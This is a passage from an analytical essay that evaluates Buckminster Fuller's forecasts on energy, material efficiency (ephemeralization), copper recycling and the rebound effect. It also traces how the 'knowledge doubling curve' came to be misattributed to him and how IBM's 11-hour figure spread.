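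Fuller chose the right energy sources but thought they were ready about half a century too early. The change he wanted has now begun. Renewable sources provide over 30 percent of the world's electricity, according to Bioenergy International, though dams still account for a large part. Installers added a record 664 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to pv Europe's *UN report*. Since panels average about 15 percent of their maximum output, the panels added that year can supply nearly 3 percent of the world's electricity.

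### Enough energy for a decent life

More recent research has revisited the World Game's question with better data. *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (2020), by Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, lists the goods and services a decent life requires and adds up the energy needed to supply them. Each household of four gets about 60 square metres of floor space, a refrigerator and a laptop, and each person gets 50 litres of water a day, health care, schooling and a modest amount of travel. The paper calculates that ten billion people could live this way in 2050 on about 149 exajoules a year, over 60 percent less than people use now.

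At the same rate of about 15 gigajoules a person, the 4.4 billion people alive in 1980 would have needed about 67 exajoules, less than a third of what homes, vehicles and industry consumed that year. Equipment in 1980 was much less efficient than that in the study, so the real requirement would have been higher, but it could probably still have been met. In this limited sense, Fuller was right that there was enough for everyone.

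Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan reached a similar result in *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?* (2024). They estimated that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards on about 30 percent of the energy and materials the world uses today. In its 2026 report, the World Bank estimated that ending extreme poverty, a narrower goal, would add greenhouse gas emissions equal to less than 5 percent of the world total.

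These studies support a much plainer life than Fuller had in mind. He spoke of "four billion billionaires" and promised to raise the poor without bringing down the rich. In the scenario from Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, everyone lives at about the same level, so people in rich countries would have smaller homes and travel less than they do now. Hickel and Sullivan want governments to move production away from luxuries and towards necessities. Both therefore depend on the kind of redistribution Fuller thought design would make unnecessary.

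### Whether a plan can leave out politics

Critics usually blame the failure on human behavior that Fuller left out of his calculations. The Sonoma Sun's *Looking back at the future* (2009), which revisits *Utopia or Oblivion*, concluded that Fuller "greatly underestimated the enormous power of greed" and was naive to believe that the truth would set people free. Greed may explain why the rich did not share more, but it does not explain well where poverty persisted. The largest falls in poverty came from economic growth in East and South Asia, much of it driven by businesses seeking a profit.

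A more serious objection is that a plan needing the consent of governments was never feasible if it had no way of getting it. Fuller replied that his plan did not need their consent. He had decided in 1927 that politics could not solve humanity's basic problems, and he set out to reform the environment instead of the people. He believed that if somebody designed a clearly better house or power source, people would adopt it voluntarily and the old arrangements would disappear. When critics called his inventions failures because he never mass-produced them, he answered that he had not been trying to make money and that new kinds of housing need half a century to get started.

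The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *World Game* gives politics a slightly larger role. It says Fuller wanted ordinary players to have better data than their elected leaders, so that their solutions would win wide public support and "ultimately force the political process" to follow. The Institute concedes that this might have seemed naive in the 1960s but argues that personal computers and the internet have since supplied the tools. Those tools do let anyone look up how many people are hungry in each country, but hunger has fallen more slowly since they arrived than the Institute's argument would suggest.

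Solar power is the best example in support of Fuller's view. Households in Pakistan have bought huge numbers of panels, without waiting for a national plan, because solar power is cheaper than electricity from the grid. But the panels became cheap partly because German governments paid people to install them in the 2000s and Chinese authorities backed the factories that made them.

Fuller's own plan also involved political action, starting with the United States and the Soviet Union giving up their weapons programmes. In his chapter on the World Game, he describes a world government that orders every industry to capture its pollution, compensates firms through tax credits and stockpiles the recovered chemicals. He does not explain how this government would come to power or what it would do about a country that refused.

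Better products alone cannot solve the problems of the places that Fuller's curve never reached. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 percent by 2050, and all but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. Solar panels and mobile phones have reached many of these countries and they help, but a clinic also needs safe roads and a government that pays the nurses.

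## Doing more with less, and the doubling of knowledge

Fuller's promise of plenty for everyone depended on ephemeralization, the trend towards doing more with less. His chief example in *Nine Chains to the Moon* was Henry Ford's assembly line, which kept producing better cars at lower cost. He saw no upper limit to such gains and thought people would eventually be able to do everything with nothing.

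Taken literally, that is impossible, since a roof needs support and a meal needs calories. Messages come closest, because only the equipment that carries them has mass.

In *Critical Path*, Fuller describes how he thought the trend worked. An inventor applies a scientific principle, and industry then builds bigger versions of the invention because they are more profitable. Doubling a ship's length gives it four times the hull surface, and so four times the friction, but eight times the cargo space. Eventually the ships outgrow the harbours and canals, and a lighter technology replaces them. Fuller's example was a 200-ton jet that could carry more passengers across the ocean in a year than the 85,000-ton liner *Queen Mary*. He was about right. A liner with 2,000 passengers that crosses every six days moves about 120,000 people a year, while a 250-seat jet that crosses once each way daily can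 move 180,000.

### The satellite and the cable

Fuller's favourite example was a quarter-ton communications satellite, which he said outperformed 175,000 tons of copper cable under the Atlantic. He called this a 700,000-fold reduction in the weight of the equipment.

The division is correct, but he left out most of the system. A satellite of that size needed a rocket of about 100 tons to launch it and a dish on the ground at each end. The first dish at Goonhilly in Cornwall, which Britain built for early transatlantic satellite links, weighs about 1,100 tons. Counting the rocket and two such dishes reduces the saving from 700,000-fold to about 80-fold, which is still very large. Engineers later made the dishes much smaller.

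Cables returned to prominence after December 1988, five years after Fuller died, when telephone companies opened the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic. It sent pulses of light through strands of glass and could carry about 40,000 calls at once, compared with about 10,000 for all the copper cables together. It also avoided the quarter-second delay on calls through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up. Undersea cables now carry about 99 percent of the data that passes between continents. Satellites still serve ships, aircraft and remote places, and companies have recently launched thousands into low orbits for that purpose.

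Fuller was therefore wrong about which technology would prevail, but the principle of doing more with less held even more strongly than he claimed. The MAREA cable between Virginia and Spain, which opened in 2018, weighs about 4,650 tons and can carry about 200 trillion bits a second, enough for about 3 billion telephone calls. If Fuller's weight for the copper cables is right, MAREA carries more than ten million times as many calls per ton as they did.

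### Metal that comes back

Fibre replaced copper in one of its main uses, yet copper mining kept growing. According to the US Geological Survey, the world's mines produced about 7 million tonnes of copper in 1980 and now produce about 23 million. Iron ore production rose from about 900 million tonnes to 2.5 billion, and tin production from about 245,000 tonnes to 300,000.

Fuller wrote that, with a few rare exceptions, "humanity need do very little further mining", because he was counting on the twenty-two-year scrap cycle. This was a claim about what was feasible, so whether he was right depends on whether there was enough metal above ground, not on whether mining grew.

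The copper mined by 1980 probably wasn't enough to give everyone the services that people in industrial countries had. Miners had dug up roughly 250 million tonnes in all of history, or about 57 kilograms for each person then alive, even if none of it had been lost. People in industrial countries had something like 150 to 200 kilograms each in the wiring, pipes and machines around them. Without more mining, designers would have had to cut the copper used for each service to about a third. They cut it much further in telephone lines, but a thinner copper wire would overheat carrying the current that a motor or a house circuit needs. Aluminium can replace copper in some of these uses, but it also has to be mined.

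Fuller also believed that scrap copper already "dwarfs" the newly mined metal, but scrap supplies only about a third of the copper the world uses, mainly because use keeps growing. Copper mining has grown by about 2.6 percent a year since 1980, and at that rate use rises 1.8-fold in twenty-two and a half years. The copper scrapped today went into products when the world used much less of it, so it could meet only about 55 percent of demand even if scrap dealers recovered all of it.

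The figure of twenty-two and a half years comes from work Fuller did in 1936 for the copper company Phelps Dodge. It led to one of the few dated forecasts that he describes in detail as a success. He counted forward from the enormous copper production of 1917 and told the company that a wave of scrap would overwhelm it in July 1939. He says that its head of research telephoned that month, told him he was absolutely right, and suggested he go to the New York docks, where he found barges piled with scrap metal.

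The story is weaker evidence than it sounds, even if Fuller remembered it accurately. He got the figure by averaging uses of copper that turn over at very different speeds, from electronics to houses, so the copper mined in 1917 would have come back as scrap over several decades, not in one wave. Fuller himself gives a simpler explanation for the barges, which is that American owners were selling scrap to Germany and Japan as those countries armed for war. He also exaggerated the original peak by saying that people mined more copper in 1917 than in all earlier history. That year's output of about 1.4 million tonnes was only around a tenth of what mines had produced since 1900.

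Fuller's argument about recovered materials held up best for sulphur. He wrote that the world's chimneys released as much sulphur each year as industry bought from the mines, and that governments should make companies capture it. Many governments did limit sulphur in fuel and smoke, and refineries and gas plants now recover so much of it that the last traditional American sulphur mine closed in 2000. But this sulphur is a by-product of oil and gas, which Fuller wanted the world to give up.

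### Why total use keeps rising

A simple identity shows how ephemeralization can be real while mining grows:

total material = people × service per person × material per unit of service

Fuller focused on the material needed per unit of service, which did fall. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world extracted about 31 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and 107 billion in 2024, counting metals, fuels, crops, timber, sand and gravel. The population grew about 2.2-fold over that period, and economic output per person, a rough stand-in for service, grew about 2.3-fold. If material use per unit of output had stayed the same, extraction would have risen fivefold. It rose about three and a half times, so each unit of output needed roughly 30 percent less material. Keeping total extraction at its 1970 level would have required an 80 percent reduction per unit.

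Doubling efficiency can fail to reduce the total amount of material used. Suppose that ten million people each own one appliance containing 2 kilograms of copper, for a total of 20 million kilograms. A new design needs only 1 kilogram and costs half as much, so people buy two each, while the population grows to twelve million. The total is now 24 million kilograms, a fifth more. If everybody had kept to one appliance, it would have fallen to 12 million.

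When greater efficiency lowers a price, people buy more, and this extra buying is called the rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Fuller's comparison of the liner and the jet looks like a similar case. The *Queen Mary* burned more than two tons of oil for each passenger on a crossing, and a modern jet burns less than a fifth of a ton. But ships carried about a million people across the Atlantic in 1957, whereas airlines now carry more than 70 million a year between the United States and Europe and burn several times as much fuel in total as the ships did. Part of that growth is due to higher incomes rather than the rebound effect.

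Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas built the effect into a model in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2017). In a simplified version, technical progress cuts the material needed for a service and its price by k percent a year, demand rises by e percent for each 1 percent fall in price, and growth in population and income adds another g percent to demand each year. Material use then grows by about g + ek − k percent a year, so it falls only if k(1 − e) exceeds g. With k at 3, e at 0.5 and g at 3, it rises by 1.5 percent a year despite steady progress. If e is 1 or more, efficiency alone cannot reduce material use.

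Magee and Devezas tested the idea on 57 materials and products and found none in which technical progress had outpaced growth in demand. Transistors have shrunk enormously, but people bought so many more chips that even silicon failed the test. They found a few materials whose use had fallen outright, but better performance was not the cause. Governments had restricted asbestos and thallium because they are poisonous, and synthetic fibres had displaced wool. These findings count against Fuller's belief that design could reduce material use without politics, though the switch from wool does fit his idea of one technology replacing another.

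### Are rich countries using less?

The best evidence on Fuller's side comes from the United States. In *The Return of Nature* (2015), Jesse Ausubel, an environmental scientist at Rockefeller University, examined American use of 100 commodities from 1900 to 2010. He found that total use of 36 had peaked, and that use of another 53 had peaked relative to the size of the economy. Andrew McAfee extended the argument in *More from Less* (2019), reporting that the country was using less steel, aluminium and copper than at its peak while its economy kept growing. He credited competition, which rewards companies for cutting costs, along with technology, public awareness and responsive government.

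Critics replied that America had moved much of its material use abroad. The figures behind both works count imported metal but not the metal inside imported cars, machines and telephones. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues tried to correct for this in *The Material Footprint of Nations* (2015) by tracing the raw materials behind everything a country consumes, wherever they came from. They found that a 10 percent rise in a country's output came with a rise of about 6 percent in its footprint. McAfee answered that America still makes most of what it uses, so imports could not explain declines as large as those he reported.

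More recent evidence supports a position somewhere between them. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that resource use often grows more slowly than the economy, but that long-lasting absolute declines are rare. In the European Union, the footprint has stayed at around 14 or 15 tonnes a person since 2010 while incomes have grown. A rich region can apparently stop using more, but the EU's level is above the world average of about 13 tonnes, so total extraction would rise if everyone lived at that level.

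### Who wrote the knowledge doubling curve

Fuller paired ephemeralization with a second trend, acceleration, meaning that people were learning ever faster how to do more with less. This is probably why so many writers credit him with the knowledge doubling curve, the claim that human knowledge doubles in ever shorter periods. Industry Tap's *Knowledge Doubling Curve* (2013), the best-known version, says Fuller noticed that knowledge had doubled about every century until 1900 and was doubling every twenty-five years by the end of the Second World War. It also says that knowledge was doubling every thirteen months by 2013 and would soon double every twelve hours. The article cites no book or lecture by Fuller.

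Other writers credit *Critical Path* with a different series, in which humanity had one unit of knowledge in the year 1, two in 1500, four in 1750 and eight in 1900. The two versions cannot both be right, because doubling every century from the year 1 to 1900 would have multiplied knowledge about 500,000 times rather than eight.

The second series is older than *Critical Path*. *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), a post on the blog Overweening Generalist, traces it to the economist Georges Anderla, who wrote *Information in 1985* (1973) for the OECD, a group of industrial countries. Alvin Silverstein repeated it in a 1979 book about immortality. Robert Anton Wilson, the novelist who reviewed *Critical Path* warmly, then named the unit a "Jesus" because the count starts around the birth of Jesus. Wilson's version continues with doublings in 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973.

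Wilson published the idea in a 1982 book, according to a Straight Dope message board discussion, *Is it possible to quantify the aggregate sum of human knowledge?* Learning Guild's *Marc My Words* dates Fuller's introduction of his curve to the same year. Someone may have credited Wilson's idea to Fuller, whom Wilson admired, but nobody seems to have documented how that happened.

The index to Fuller's *Critical Path* gives little support for the attribution. Its entry for "Knowledge" only refers to other headings, and its long entry for "Accelerating acceleration" lists nothing about knowledge doubling. The figures may still appear in the book, since an index can miss a passage. But even if Fuller repeated Anderla's series, it was not his discovery. The century and twenty-five-year figures remain unsourced.

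Fuller certainly published a chart, first in 1946, of the dates on which scientists isolated the chemical elements. He used the shrinking gaps between discoveries to illustrate the acceleration of science. The chart measures something real, but the discovery of elements cannot accelerate for long. Chemists found the last new element in nature, francium, in 1939, and physicists have since made only about one every three years.

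### The eleven hours

The most extreme figure comes from IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a sales paper about data storage. It projects that in four years "the world's information base will be doubling in size every 11 hours", but gives no calculation or source. The paper does not mention Fuller, and it is about stored digital data, not knowledge. It describes much of that data as clutter that companies should delete.

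IBM's projection was impossible, because doubling every eleven hours would, in about four months, turn a single bit into more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues, 2007) forecast for the same period that the data people created and copied each year would grow from 161 exabytes (161 billion gigabytes) in 2006 to 988 exabytes in 2010, doubling about every eighteen months. The storage company EMC (2011) later reported that the world's information was more than doubling every two years, so IBM's rate was too fast by a factor of roughly 1,600.

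Later writers repeated the figure but changed its subject and its date. A year after IBM's forecast had failed, Dikian (2011), in *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours*, put it under the heading "The Knowledge Doubling Curve" but did not mention Fuller. Industry Tap added Fuller's name, rounded eleven hours up to twelve and attributed the growth to the "internet of things", a phrase that IBM's paper does not use. Learning Guild then moved the deadline to 2020. A post to an internet mailing list, *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?*, includes a similar projection, that knowledge would double every 73 days by 2020, and credits it to a teachers' conference in 1992.

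### Data, papers and knowledge

Researchers who measured the growth of publications more carefully found that it was much slower. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), the historian Derek Price found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years. In *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann and colleagues estimated that scientific publications had grown by 4.1 percent a year over the long run, doubling about every seventeen years. The rate rose and fell with industrialisation and wars but never approached a doubling every year.

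If knowledge had doubled every year from 1982 to 2026, it would have increased about 18-trillion-fold. At 4.1 percent a year, the number of publications would have increased about sixfold over the same period.

Library counts also show growth at a steady rate, whereas the curve requires doubling to get ever faster. Wilken (1999), in *re:knowledge doubling*, repeats an estimate that the number of books deposited each year in Cambridge's library had doubled every 33 years for five centuries. Forecasts that assume steady growth can also be wrong. According to SmartData Collective, the librarian Fremont Rider estimated in 1944 that American university libraries were doubling every sixteen years and speculated that Yale would have 200 million volumes by 2040. At that rate, Yale would now have more than 100 million volumes, but it has about 15 million.

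None of these counts measures knowledge. Data includes every copy of every film and photograph. Gantz and colleagues calculated that the data from 2006 alone was about 3 million times the information in all the books ever written, but people did not learn that much in a year. Counting publications comes closer, but some papers repeat earlier ones, some are wrong, and a single good theory can replace many observations. The same Straight Dope discussion raises the question of how many units of knowledge Newton's first law of motion would be worth, or the Roman arch. Without a way to answer that, nobody can check the forecast that "knowledge doubles every thirteen months."
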